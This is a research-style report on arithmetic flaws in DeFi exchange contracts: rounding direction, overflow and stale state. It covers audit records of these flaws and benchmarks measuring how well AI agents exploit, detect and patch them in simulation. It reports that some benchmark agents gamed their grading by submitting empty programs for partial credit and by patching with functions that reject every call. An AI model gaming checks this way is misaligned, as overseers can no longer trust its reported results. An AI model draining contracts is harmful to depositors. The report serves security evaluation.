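The contract had a minimum balance that should have kept reserves out of this range, but it checked the minimum only when someone set up the pool, so later transactions could take the reserves below it. The developers had recognized that small balances were dangerous, and an early audit of Balancer V1 had warned about rounding. Uniswap v2's locked shares are a stronger safeguard because nobody can ever redeem them. The yETH contract had the opposite fault, since it ran setup code in a pool that had been trading for years.

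### Four assumptions that failed

The failures so far fall into four groups, and some incidents belong to more than one.

| Failure | Incidents | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rounding direction | Balancer V2, KyberSwap, Bunni, the Balancer V1-style pool | One unit is too small to matter |
| Lost digits | Cetus, yETH | Every intermediate result fits in the space the code gives it |
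| Stale state | yETH, KyberSwap | Stored figures still describe the pool |
| Solver outside its valid range | yETH | The solver reaches the right answer from any balances and any starting guess |

Balancer V2 is the simplest case of wrong direction. Bunni is a borderline one, because its rounding was correct for a single withdrawal.

Cetus lost digits from the high end of a number, yETH's product term lost digits from the low end, and yETH's final subtraction lost a minus sign. Verichains' *Denaria Finance Exploit* describes a smaller case of a lost minus sign, in which the exchange Denaria lost about $165,618 on 5 April 2026. Denaria's code repeatedly rounded down when adding and up when subtracting, which turned a figure that should have been zero into −1. The code then converted −1 to an unsigned integer without checking its sign, which produced the largest number the contract could store.

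A rounding error can cause stale state, as it did in both KyberSwap and yETH, but the damage then no longer depends on the size of the error.

The solver's failure differs from the others because the same method could also have gone wrong with exact arithmetic. With more decimal places, yETH's product term might have survived the first damaging deposit. The final subtraction would still have given a negative number, and a contract that checked for negative results would have rejected the deposit.

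## How common these errors are and what earlier reviews had seen

All the failures described so far became known because someone lost money. Judging how common such errors are requires looking at larger collections of attacks and at contracts that nobody has attacked. Auditors had read much of the faulty code before the thefts, and several had written about its rounding.

### Rounding among fifty large attacks

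Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks*, studied 50 attacks from April 2022 to April 2025 that caused about $1.09 billion in losses. They collected up to 100 recent attacks from each of four public lists, then chose cases with large losses on Ethereum and compatible networks. Each case had to involve a flaw in a contract, which excluded thefts that needed only a stolen key, and had to have a report that explained the flaw clearly. Three of the lists supplied 100 attacks each and the fourth supplied 37. The starting set of 337 is the sum of these, so it probably counts some attacks more than once.

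The most common causes were price manipulation and faulty access control, in which a contract lets the wrong person use a function. Each accounted for 13 attacks, and together they cost about $698 million. In their summary by cause, Rezaei and colleagues attribute four attacks and $36.9 million in losses to rounding errors. But their list of individual attacks gives rounding as a cause of five, with losses of $47.1 million, and no four of those losses add up to $36.9 million. Going by the individual entries, rounding contributed to 10% of the attacks and about 4% of the losses.

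Two other entries look wrong. The trading service LI.FI appears twice with the same date and loss, and the $85 million entered for the exchange WooFi is ten times Rekt's figure. Correcting both would lower the total to about $1.01 billion and raise rounding's share only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

None of the five rounding cases involved an AMM. Sonne Finance ($20 million), zkLend ($9.6 million), Hundred Finance ($7.4 million) and Abracadabra ($6.5 million) are lending services, and Raft ($3.6 million) issued a coin pegged to the dollar. Lending services also keep accounts in shares, and an attacker can inflate the price of a share until a rounding error is worth exploiting, as happened at Radiant Capital. The five cases are good evidence that rounding errors can be costly, but they can't show how often AMMs fail this way. They are also not independent, since according to Trail of Bits the attackers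 of Hundred and Sonne used the same vulnerability, 13 months apart.

The sample does include two AMM cases with arithmetic errors, but neither is classified as rounding. Rezaei and colleagues file Velocore, which lost $6.8 million, under integer underflow, the kind of wrapped subtraction that also occurred at yETH. They file KyberSwap under business logic. Counting it as a rounding case would double the losses attributed to rounding, to about $95 million. However, when they sort the same attacks by root cause, they classify only three of the five rounding cases as arithmetic errors. Those three, Sonne, zkLend and Raft, lost $33 million in total. They put Hundred under faulty pricing models and Abracadabra under inconsistent state. The losses attributed to rounding in this sample therefore vary almost threefold depending on the classification.

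The choice of dates affects estimates of what arithmetic errors cost even more. The sample ends in April 2025, and between May and November of that year arithmetic failures at Cetus, Bunni, Balancer and Yearn cost about $360 million. That is nearly eight times what the five rounding cases had cost in three years, although more than half of it came from Cetus, which was an overflow error.

### Imprecise arithmetic in ordinary contracts

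In *NumScout*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked for numerical errors whether or not anyone had exploited them. They searched 1,199 audit reports from 29 security firms for terms such as "precision" and "rounding", and found 109 that described a specific numerical defect. They sorted the recurring defects into five categories, excluding ordinary overflow, which earlier tools already detect.

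Chen and colleagues then wrote a program, also called NumScout, to find these defects. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a contract with symbols in place of actual inputs and uses a solver to check whether any input could trigger an error. A language model first filters out functions unrelated to calculations or payments, which saves time. They ran the program on 6,617 Ethereum contracts that had handled more than 100 transactions and held ether. It flagged 1,774 of them, or 26.8%.

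| Category | What goes wrong | Contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Minor Amount Retention | A remainder from an uneven division stays in the contract for good | 983 (14.9%) |
| Div In Path | A truncated quotient decides which branch of the code runs | 561 (8.5%) |
| Operator Order Issue | The code divides before it multiplies | 306 (4.6%) |
| Precision Loss Trend | The code rounds in the wrong direction | 114 (1.7%) |
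| Exchange Problem | A user pays and receives nothing, or receives something for nothing | 39 (0.6%) |

Many of these defects inconvenience users but are of little use to a thief. A game that divides its prize among several winners may leave a few units stuck in the contract. A sale that requires more than 3 ether may reject a payment of 3.5, because the code truncates 3.5 to 3 before comparing. KyberSwap's failure was similar to this second defect but more dangerous, since a rounded price determined whether the contract updated its liquidity.

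The two rarest categories, Precision Loss Trend and Exchange Problem, come closest to the AMM failures. Precision Loss Trend covers, for instance, an exchange that rounds its fee down and so gives the fraction to the trader. The example of an Exchange Problem comes from a Trail of Bits audit of Balancer V1. Balancer V1 rounded payments to the nearest unit, so someone who asked for few enough pool shares owed less than half a unit, paid nothing and still received the shares. NumScout flagged at most 153 contracts in these two categories, or 2.3%.

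Chen and colleagues measured NumScout's accuracy by checking a random sample of 95 contracts by hand. NumScout had reported 39 defects, of which 35 were real, a precision of 89.7%. It had missed another 11, so it found about three-quarters of the defects present. The sample contained only three reports in each of the two rarest categories. All six were correct, but a program that was right only half the time would still get all three reports in a category right one time in eight.

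All 11 misses came from code with too many paths for NumScout to explore in the time allowed. AMM pricing code often has many paths, so NumScout may do worst on the contracts that matter most here. Its test for wrong rounding flags contracts that round payouts up or round payments to different people differently. Balancer V2 instead rounded an intermediate amount down, so it would probably have passed. The sample also leaves out many AMMs because their pools, like Uniswap v2's, hold ether only as a token and so have no ether balance.

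The 26.8% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of busy contracts that contained imprecise arithmetic, but not of the share an attacker could steal from. The auditors whose reports supplied the categories had rated 75 of the defects low severity, 33 medium and 12 high.

### What auditors had written about the code

OpenZeppelin's early audit of Balancer V1 rated a rounding problem as low severity. Because the code rounded to the nearest unit, the error sometimes favored the user. In the audit's example, someone who bought about 17.86 shares of a pool with 100 shares paid 35.71429 tokens instead of 35.71429465. The auditors expected transaction costs to make such a trade unprofitable under most conditions.

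They also described an exception. If a token were worth $1 million, taking an extra 0.000004 of it would earn $4 per transaction, and bots might repeat the trade until the pool was empty. The attacker in August 2026 didn't need a valuable token, and instead shrank the pool until one of the token's smallest units was a large part of a payment. OpenZeppelin had recommended rounding every transfer in the pool's favor, and noted that it had not calculated the largest possible error for swaps. The Defiant's *Balancer Warns Legacy V1 LPs to Exit After Pool-Draining Bug* reports that nobody could pause the old pools, so Balancer could only urge their remaining users to leave.

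Brener and colleagues write that four firms reviewed parts of Balancer V2, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin's first audit, in February and March 2021, came before the override that made the scaling step unsafe. Its second ran from 23 August to 10 September 2021. By then the override had been in the meta-stable pools for five weeks, and the developers added it to the linear pools during the audit. But OpenZeppelin had agreed to examine only changes to the ordinary stable pool and its mathematics, which did not use the override. Ten days after the audit ended, the developers added the type of pool that the attacker later emptied. Brener and colleagues, who work for OpenZeppelin, write that the firm audited versions of the code from before the flaw. This is true of the contracts it examined, but other parts of the project already had the flaw at the time of the second audit.

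Trail of Bits came closer. In April 2021 it used a fuzzer to find several other rounding errors in V2, and its report included an appendix on how to choose rounding directions. It labelled its October finding about the linear pools "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could profit from the rounding as Balancer had configured those pools. It recommended fuzz testing the rounding direction in every operation.

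Trail of Bits reviewed the composable stable pools in September 2022, but the scope excluded the library with the stable-pool math. That exclusion may not fully explain why the reviewers missed the flaw, because the override was in the composable pool's own contract. To recognize the danger, a reviewer had to connect the override with a rounding step elsewhere in the code and with a finding from the previous year about a different type of pool.

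ChainSecurity audited KyberSwap's relaunched contracts in April and May 2023 and judged the precision of their arithmetic "good". The review focused on changes since an earlier audit and left out two general math libraries, but it covered the calculation that failed in November. The auditors found that when a payment exactly reached a boundary, the price could arrive there without the contract switching to the next range's liquidity. They rated the finding low severity and marked it as corrected after Kyber's fix.

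The rating came from a grid that combines a problem's likelihood and impact. A high-impact problem rates at least medium on this grid, however unlikely, so the auditors cannot have expected a large loss. Likelihood is also hard to judge for this kind of flaw, because an attacker can choose a state that ordinary traders almost never reach. Rarity in normal trading should therefore not lower the rating.

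Bunni's auditors gave the broadest warnings. Rekt reports that Pashov Audit Group found 45 issues in 2024, six of them critical. In January 2025 Trail of Bits criticized the lack of a systematic approach to rounding and separately reported a way to manipulate excess liquidity. In June Cyfrin found more than 50 issues. It missed the withdrawal flaw but said it was "statistically likely that there are more complex bugs still present" and recommended another audit and better fuzz tests before Bunni took in significant sums.

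Bunni's deposits nevertheless rose from $2.4 million to $23.9 million between 31 July and 1 August, a month before the theft. An attacker can't take more than the pools hold, so if deposits had stayed at $2.4 million, the loss would have been at most that much instead of $8.4 million. Cyfrin could not say where the next bug was, but following its advice would have limited the damage from any bug. Rekt blames Bunni for choosing growth over safety. Rekt is anonymous and tends to assign blame, but it bases this criticism on Cyfrin's own reply to its questions, and the timing of the deposits supports it.

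### From flaw to theft

The table compares these findings with the dates of the thefts. For Cetus, it draws on the review history described earlier.

| Incident | Flaw in the code | What reviewers had reported | Their rating | Exploited | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer V1-style pool | By early 2021 | Rounding that could favor the user | Low | August 2026 | More than 5 years |
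| Balancer V2 | July to September 2021 | The same rounding, in another type of pool | Undetermined | November 2025 | About 4 years |
| KyberSwap | By May 2023 | A neighboring case at the same boundary | Low, corrected | November 2023 | At least 6 months |
| Cetus | 2023 | A similar flaw in the Aptos version, corrected | None for the Sui flaw | May 2025 | About 2 years |
| Bunni | Probably by June 2025 | No systematic approach to rounding, more bugs likely | None for the flaw itself | September 2025 | Probably at least 2 months |

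The yETH pool had an audit behind it as well. ChainSecurity reviewed it in June 2023, more than two years before the theft.

Only the two Balancer rows include a finding about the rounding behavior that an attacker later used. In both cases the auditors noticed that the rounding went in the wrong direction, but could not show, or did not expect, a serious loss. At KyberSwap and Cetus, reviewers found one form of a problem and the developers corrected it, but a close variant remained or appeared. A label such as "corrected" therefore covers the case the auditors described, but not necessarily the assumption behind it.

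Attacks can come much sooner once a flaw is public. Blockworks' *Balancer pools exploited after last week’s vulnerability reveal* describes an attack on other Balancer V2 pools in August 2023, a week after the company had disclosed a critical vulnerability and asked liquidity providers to withdraw. The warning had led providers to take out most of the money, but it had also alerted attackers that a flaw existed. An early estimate put the theft at $900,000. Chen, Shao and colleagues mention a precision-related theft of more than $2.12 million from Balancer, which is probably the same incident.

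### Why attackers turned to arithmetic

Trail of Bits attributes the change partly to a shortage of easier targets. The largest thefts of 2021 involved stolen private keys, weak access control and compromised websites. Those of 2022 included several attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains. Rounding attacks spread in 2023 with Hundred Finance and continued in 2024 with Sonne. Trail of Bits argues that by then years of testing had removed the simpler flaws from major protocols, and attackers had become more skilled in response.

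The firm has revised its own standards too. In 2021 it rated the arithmetic of Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" for codebase maturity, but it now rates any project without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak". So its 2021 ratings reflected what auditors then expected attackers to try, as well as the quality of the code.

This account fits the Balancer V2 theft well, since the protocol had been audited repeatedly. The evidence from the 50 attacks is weaker. None of the five rounding cases dates from 2022, but only four of the 50 attacks happened that year. If the rounding cases were spread at random across the sample, there would still be about a 65% chance that none fell in 2022.

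Easier flaws also persisted. The company Infini lost $49.5 million to an access control failure in February 2025, more than the five rounding cases cost together. Trail of Bits itself says stolen keys remain a major risk, so its argument is best limited to large, well-tested protocols.

AMMs also came to use more complex arithmetic, which gave attackers more places to look for errors. KyberSwap turned every fee into liquidity, the yETH pool approximated an eight-token invariant, and Bunni recalculated its liquidity for each trade. Even if attackers had not become more skilled, these designs would have produced more arithmetic failures than Uniswap v2's multiplication and division. Attackers' skill and the more complex arithmetic probably both contributed. To separate their effects, we would need to know how much effort attackers spent on each kind of flaw, and no incident list records that.

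Larger collections of attacks do not establish how common these errors are. Kou and Shen (2026), in *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost*, examined 901 programs from DeFiHackLabs, a repository in which volunteers reconstruct past exploits. The repository has 36 reconstructions for 2021, 220 for 2023, 159 for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to October. About 38% of the reconstructions never touch an AMM. These numbers depend on how many attacks volunteers chose to reconstruct and on how many took place.

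Kou and Shen found no cause label for 23.9% of the files, and the unlabeled share falls from 41% for 2022 to 10% for 2026. Apparent growth in any one cause might therefore come partly from more complete labeling in recent years. Labels matter less when researchers read the code itself, but careful reading can also change a result. Using software, Kou and Shen first found that the attacker moved a price and then traded back through the same pool in 45.6% of price manipulation cases. They then read 48 of the remaining files by hand and found eight more, which raised the share to 51.0%.

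### What incident records leave out

An incident list shows how many attacks succeeded, but not how many flawed contracts remain. Suppose 1,000 pools round in the wrong direction and attackers have robbed five of them. They have found half of the exploitable pools if there are ten, but only 1% if there are 500. The list is the same in both cases, though the second leaves far more pools open to attack. NumScout's count is no substitute, because it includes harmless defects, misses complex ones and covers a different group of contracts.

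The number of sound contracts is also unknown. Uniswap v2's check on the product of its reserves has never appeared in a list of failures, but neither have many small pools that nobody has examined. A pool without a theft may have good arithmetic, or it may hold too little money to attract an attacker. Lists of large losses add to this bias by leaving out small thefts. The smallest loss among the fifty attacks was $355,000, so the Balancer V1 theft of $234,000 and Denaria's loss of about $166,000 would have been too small for the list even if they had happened early enough to be included.

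Waiting times have a similar problem, since they are known only for flaws that someone has exploited. In October 2025, Balancer V2's code would have counted as having run safely for four years, despite its error. A flaw that will cause its first loss in 2030 is not in the table above, so the typical wait may be longer than the table shows. Years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that code is sound, particularly if few people had the skill or incentive to search it for flaws.

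The categories are uncertain because analysts disagree about causes. They have attributed the KyberSwap theft to rounding, to business logic and to reentrancy. For Balancer V2, Brener and colleagues blame the step that always rounded down, while BlockSec's later summary describes price manipulation made possible by inconsistent rounding when the code scales amounts up and back down. These two descriptions are compatible, but a researcher who sorts incidents by keyword could put the same theft in different categories. Kou and Shen count a case as price or oracle manipulation if its label contains "price", "manipulat", "inflation" or "exchangerate", so a rounding attack that works by inflating a share price could easily be counted there.

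Hindsight can also distort how people read the audit record, because after a theft anyone can search old reports for the sentence that came closest to predicting it. To know whether such sentences are useful warnings, we would also have to count the protocols that received similar ones and never lost money. Chen, Shao and colleagues found specific numerical defects in 109 of their 1,199 reports, or about 9%, and the share is probably higher for AMMs, which do more arithmetic than most contracts. It is therefore not surprising in itself that an earlier audit of a robbed AMM reported a rounding problem.

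Even so, the two Balancer findings are stronger evidence than a general remark about precision. Both described rounding behavior that could hurt the pool, and both came with advice that could be followed without knowing how an attack would work. An auditor's failure to find a profitable attack is only limited evidence that none exists, because an attacker may start from a different pool, with more time and better tools.

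## Tests of AI agents told to profit from flawed contracts

Attackers can now use AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. Since 2025 several groups have measured how well these agents can profit from flawed contracts. All the tests ran in simulation, so the agents took no real money. The best scores have risen quickly, but very few of the published results concern rounding.

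### Why contracts make good test problems

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built one of these tests in a research program at the AI company Anthropic, note that pricing an ordinary software flaw requires guesses about the software's users and the cost of repairs. A contract holds money, so a researcher can simulate an attack and count what the attacker gains. The code is usually public, and the simulation is exact. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that every computer on the network gets the same result from the same starting state and transactions. A researcher can therefore copy the blockchain as it stood just before a real theft and let an agent try its own attack.

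Profit also shows that a flaw is real. An agent that only describes a rounding error may be wrong about its consequences, which it can demonstrate by ending the simulation with more ether. Xiao and colleagues count an attack only if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency, which keeps agents from passing with tiny trading profits. But the score ignores any error the agent could not make profitable. An agent that found Balancer's rounding error but could not amplify it would score zero, although it would have got as far as Trail of Bits did in 2021.

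A score in dollars measures damage better than it measures skill. Xiao and colleagues compared 48 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2025 and found almost no correlation between the complexity of the code and the money lost. The loss depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

### From search programs to language models

Researchers automated the search for attacks before language models were good enough to help. Chen, Beillahi and Long (2022) built FlashSyn, a program that looks for profitable flash-loan attacks. The user lists functions an attacker might call, and FlashSyn searches for the order to call them in and the amounts to use. It runs each function thousands of times on a copy of the blockchain and approximates the results, either with a polynomial or by using the nearest known result. An optimizer then looks for the amounts with the highest predicted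 profit, and FlashSyn checks the prediction by running the real contracts. If the actual profit differs, it collects more data around that point and tries again. It found an attack on every protocol in its test set, in about nine minutes on average.

The approximation was necessary because the exact code was too hard to analyze. Chen, Beillahi and Long tried symbolic execution on the function that computes StableSwap's invariant D. The analysis ran out of memory, even after they removed the main loop and limited the pool to two coins.

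FlashSyn uses a smooth formula fitted to ordinary trades, which leaves out steps of one unit, so it can hardly predict a profit from rounding. It was also built to find design flaws, such as prices that a large trade can manipulate, and not errors in the code. It would probably have missed the flaw in Balancer V2.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, replaced the fixed search with a language model. Their system, A1, gives the model six tools, including ones that fetch a contract's code, read its stored values and run a proposed attack. If the attack fails, A1 reports what went wrong and the model revises the attack, with up to five test runs in all. They tried six models on 36 past incidents, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. On the 27 incidents from an existing test set, A1 succeeded on 17 and the fuzzer ItyFuzz on 10.

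These attacks earned $9.33 million in simulation, $8.59 million of it from the 2021 Uranium theft. Five of the 26 successes earned practically nothing. Gervais and Zhou's table of successes lists the revenue from each incident but not the type of flaw, so it has no separate score for arithmetic errors. They also asked for a "conceptually simple" strategy, which would steer a model away from a long series of tuned trades like the one at Balancer.

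Gervais and Zhou also estimated that, if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, such a search becomes profitable for an attacker once an exploit is worth about $6,000 and for a defender once it is worth about $60,000. A reward for defenders of 10% of the money at risk would explain the tenfold gap.

### SCONE-bench and its two largest cases

In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They took the cases from DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer repository of reconstructed exploits. Each agent received the contract's code and current balances, and had 60 minutes to write a working attack. Ten models each got eight tries per contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

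Many of these thefts were already public when developers collected the models' training data, so a model might have read how the attack worked. Xiao and colleagues therefore also scored the models on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts (56%), for up to $4.6 million.

Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of that money. On FPC alone, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked more of the affected pools. FPC supplied about 95% of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 earned on the contracts it could not have read about. Xiao and colleagues report that the models' revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but because two contracts hold so much of the money, this trend depends heavily on when a model first solved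 them. The success rate is a steadier measure, and it also rose steeply, from 2% to 56% in a year.

SCONE-bench's published results do not separate arithmetic flaws from other kinds. Xiao and colleagues use the Balancer theft as an example of a contract exploit, but the totals show that no model reproduced it in full among the later cases. The 17 contracts other than FPC and WebKeyDAO together yielded about $370,000, far less than attackers took from Balancer, Bunni or Yearn in the autumn of 2025. Either the models failed on these protocols or the later cases did not include them.

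Reproducing a known theft is easier than discovering a flaw, because the researchers have already chosen a vulnerable contract. To test discovery, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Neither was a rounding error. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate rewards also changed balances, and the other did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees.

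The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, which left an average profit of $109 per exploit. Four days after the agents found the fee flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The experiment shows that searching blindly for new flaws could already be slightly profitable in 2025. It provides little evidence about AMMs, because the researchers selected recently traded tokens, and few of those are likely to be pools. Nobody knows how many flaws both agents missed.

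### Finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that scores three tasks separately. In the "detect" task, an agent reviews a project's code and earns credit for each serious flaw it finds that human auditors had also found. In "patch", it must remove a flaw without breaking the contract. In "exploit", it must drain a contract's funds on a private blockchain. OpenAI built EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm. Most of the flaws come from contests in which auditors compete to find them, and many never led to a theft.

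The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports scores from the benchmark's launch in February 2026, when it had 120 flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most flaws (45.6%), while GPT-5.3-Codex repaired the most (41.5%) and exploited the most (72%). OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. According to Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), the best models could exploit fewer than 20% of the critical flaws when the project began.

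These percentages refer to different sets of flaws, so they don't show that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that the patch and exploit tasks use smaller sets, and Peng and colleagues count only 24 flaws in the exploit task. The scores are also unstable. When Peng and colleagues repeated the exploit task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead with 61%. In the detect task, changing the software that connects a model to its tools changed the score by up to five percentage points.

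Some of EVMbench's answers were also wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the flaws from the most recent audits and found at least four "high severity" ones that nobody could exploit. One was a supposed underflow, a wrapped subtraction like the one at yETH, but the contract uses a version of Solidity that cancels the transaction when that happens. An agent that understood this would lose credit for not reporting the flaw. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in finding fault with a rival's test. Its objection is still sound, because anyone can check how that version of Solidity handles subtraction. Four wrong answers out of 120 could change a detect score by about three points, enough to reorder closely ranked models.

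*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three tasks to 541 real thefts, also from DeFiHackLabs. Its exploit score is the share of the original attacker's profit that the agent obtains, capped at 100% and averaged over 200 cases. A huge theft therefore counts no more than a small one, which avoids SCONE-bench's problem with outliers. For detection, an agent must name both the type of flaw and the function that needs repair. A patch must block the original attack and still allow legitimate past transactions to succeed.

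In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best scores for detection (37.5%), exploitation (43.7%) and patching (23.4%). Its attacks earned $57.4 million in simulation and cost $2.39 per case to produce. Many failed patches blocked legitimate use along with the attacks. Patches from Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but the contract also kept working for ordinary users in only 1.1% of cases.

Agents also exploited gaps in the test's own specification. An early version gave partial credit for an attack program that compiled, so agents submitted empty programs. In the patch task, agents made a function reject every call, which blocked the attack along with all normal use. Huang and colleagues removed the partial credit and added the check on legitimate transactions.

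In a typical attempt, an agent earned nothing for many steps, made a small profit, and then reached its maximum profit within a few more steps. The instructions encouraged this pattern by telling agents to scale up after a first success. But the pattern also fits the difference between KyberSwap and Bunni, because an agent can measure its progress only after its first profit.

### Why exploit scores range from zero to 100%

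Peng and colleagues collected 22 real incidents that happened after the release of the models they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases where they could grade its answer. But when five agents tried to exploit all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Peng and colleagues concluded that building a working attack can be harder than finding the flaw.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January 2026, later than the training cutoff of every model they tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12.

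The results cannot differ only because Mythos Preview is a stronger model than those Peng and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in the original SCONE-bench, yet its successor, Opus 4.6, had no success in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The amount of help given to the agents also differed between the tests.

| Test | What the agent received | Time and tries | Best exploit result |
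|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 2025 | The code, contract data and 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency | 60 minutes, eight tries | Opus 4.5: 13 of 20 recent contracts |
| Peng and colleagues' incidents | A copy of the blockchain, with no hints | Six hours | All five agents: 0 of 22 |
| CyberChainBench | The type of flaw and the faulty function | 30 minutes, repeated tests | GPT-5.5: 43.7% of the original profits |

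SCONE-bench gave its agents a million ether, so they did not need flash loans. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, and many failed to combine loans, token approvals and trades into one working sequence. They also spent much of their time looking up data that SCONE-bench supplied at the start. The incidents differed too, and some of the 22 that Peng and colleagues used may have been harder. Their score of zero is therefore good evidence that those agents could not carry out a whole attack unaided, but weak evidence that they could not exploit a flaw if given the funds and data.

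Hints have a large effect when everything else stays the same. According to Peng and colleagues, EVMbench found that GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when the model was told which mechanism was broken, and to 95.8% when it was also told how the attack would be graded. With the hint about the mechanism, the model repaired 90.2% of the flaws in the patch task. Real attackers can get similar hints from an old audit report or someone else's attack, as the copycats at Balancer did.

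Even for detection tasks, the CyberChainBench instructions tell the agent that the contract has a confirmed vulnerability, which an auditor cannot know in advance. Neither EVMbench nor the repeat by Peng and colleagues deducts points for false alarms, so an agent can improve its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. A developer who had to check all those reports might find the agent much less useful than its score suggests.

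The contract scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 date from May and June, and probably understate what the strongest models can now do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 and its general-release version, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest hacking ability of any models the company had released. The four hacking tests it lists cover targets such as web browsers and open-source software, but not smart contracts. Success rates on the updated SCONE-bench cannot rise further, because Mythos Preview solved every case.

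### Memory of published attacks

A high score may partly reflect memorization. Peng and colleagues point out that about 36 of the 40 code bases in EVMbench date from before August 2025, and most of their flaws were described in public reports. OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Agents have no internet access during the test, but this does not prevent a model from recalling an audit report that was in its training data.

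Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing older incidents with those from 2025 onward. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on the older incidents to 20.9% on the newer ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. They suggest that memory helps more with detection than with exploitation. A published post-mortem often names the type of flaw and the faulty function, which is all the detection task requires, whereas an exploit requires a new, working program. Every agent in the exploit task also receives the flaw type and function, so remembering them gives no advantage.

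One weakness of the comparison is that Huang and colleagues treat every incident since the start of 2025 as later than all the models' training data. The training-data dates OpenZeppelin gives for two of the tested models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, fall well into 2025. Some of the supposedly new incidents were therefore probably in the training data, and the effect of memorization may be larger than measured. But recent flaws may also be harder to find, which would produce a drop even without memorization.

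In SCONE-bench, the agents' success rate was 56% on contracts exploited after the cutoffs, compared with 51% on the whole set. Together with Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12, this makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the agents' success at exploiting flaws, though it could still explain a good part of their success at detecting them.

### Overflow compared with rounding

The headline results of A1, SCONE-bench and EVMbench do not include a separate score for arithmetic flaws. CyberChainBench comes closest, classifying 32% of its cases as "accounting errors". This category includes rounding, lost precision and overflow, but also mistakes such as a wrong fee formula. Huang and colleagues report no exploit score for it.

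Every model's most common misclassification was labeling an accounting error as price manipulation. The paper's example is a rounding error in a trading function that an attacker exploits with a flash loan, as happened in several of the AMM thefts. Human analysts also have trouble with this distinction, as they did with Balancer V2. An agent that gives the wrong label scores zero, even if it has identified the right function, so the low detection scores may understate how well agents recognize faulty arithmetic.

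The few results on individual flaws suggest that overflow is easier for agents than rounding. All or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 incidents that Peng and colleagues collected, and one of the paper's examples from these six is an unchecked multiplication that overflowed.

Exploiting an overflow can be harder than recognizing one. In January 2026 the computing service Truebit lost about $26 million, which BlockSec traces to an overflow in the formula that priced its token. The failure resembles the one at Cetus, because the contract used an old version of Solidity that does not check for overflow by default. Truebit was among the 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench, and Cheng and colleagues report that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited it. Mythos Preview took about $35 million from all 12 contracts, and no other model took more than about $20 million,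 so Opus 4.7 must have taken less from Truebit than the real attacker did.

The clearest result on rounding direction comes from an EVMbench project by the lending service Abracadabra. Auditors had found four serious flaws in the project's code, including a multiplication that rounded the wrong way. Peng and colleagues ran 26 combinations of model, settings and software on it. Claude Opus 4.6 found two of the other flaws, but none of the 26 found the rounding error.

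This is only one flaw, and most combinations had a single try. The 26 results are also not independent, because 16 of them come from different settings of two models. However, Peng and colleagues name subtle rounding errors among the features of the tasks that agents found hardest. The AI agent in banteg's transcript found yETH's unsafe subtraction but few of the steps before it, which fits this pattern.

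The difference may arise because an overflow breaks a rule that applies everywhere. A result must fit in the space the code gives it, and a reviewer can often check this by reading one line. The right rounding direction depends on who gains from the rounding, and the answer may lie in a different contract. To score on an exploit task, an agent must also find a state in which the error is profitable, which Balancer's auditors did not manage. Testing agents on pools whose only flaw is a rounding error, with separate scores for spotting the error and finding a profitable state, would show which step stops them.

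## Optimizers that exploit numerical error outside finance, and what carries over

The agents in those tests attacked contracts because researchers told them to. Searches run for other purposes have also exploited arithmetic errors, though nobody asked them to. Researchers have described such cases since the 1990s, first in simulations of evolving creatures and more recently in programs that AI models write. These cases help us judge how far the lessons of the AMM thefts apply to trained AI systems.

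### Energy from nowhere

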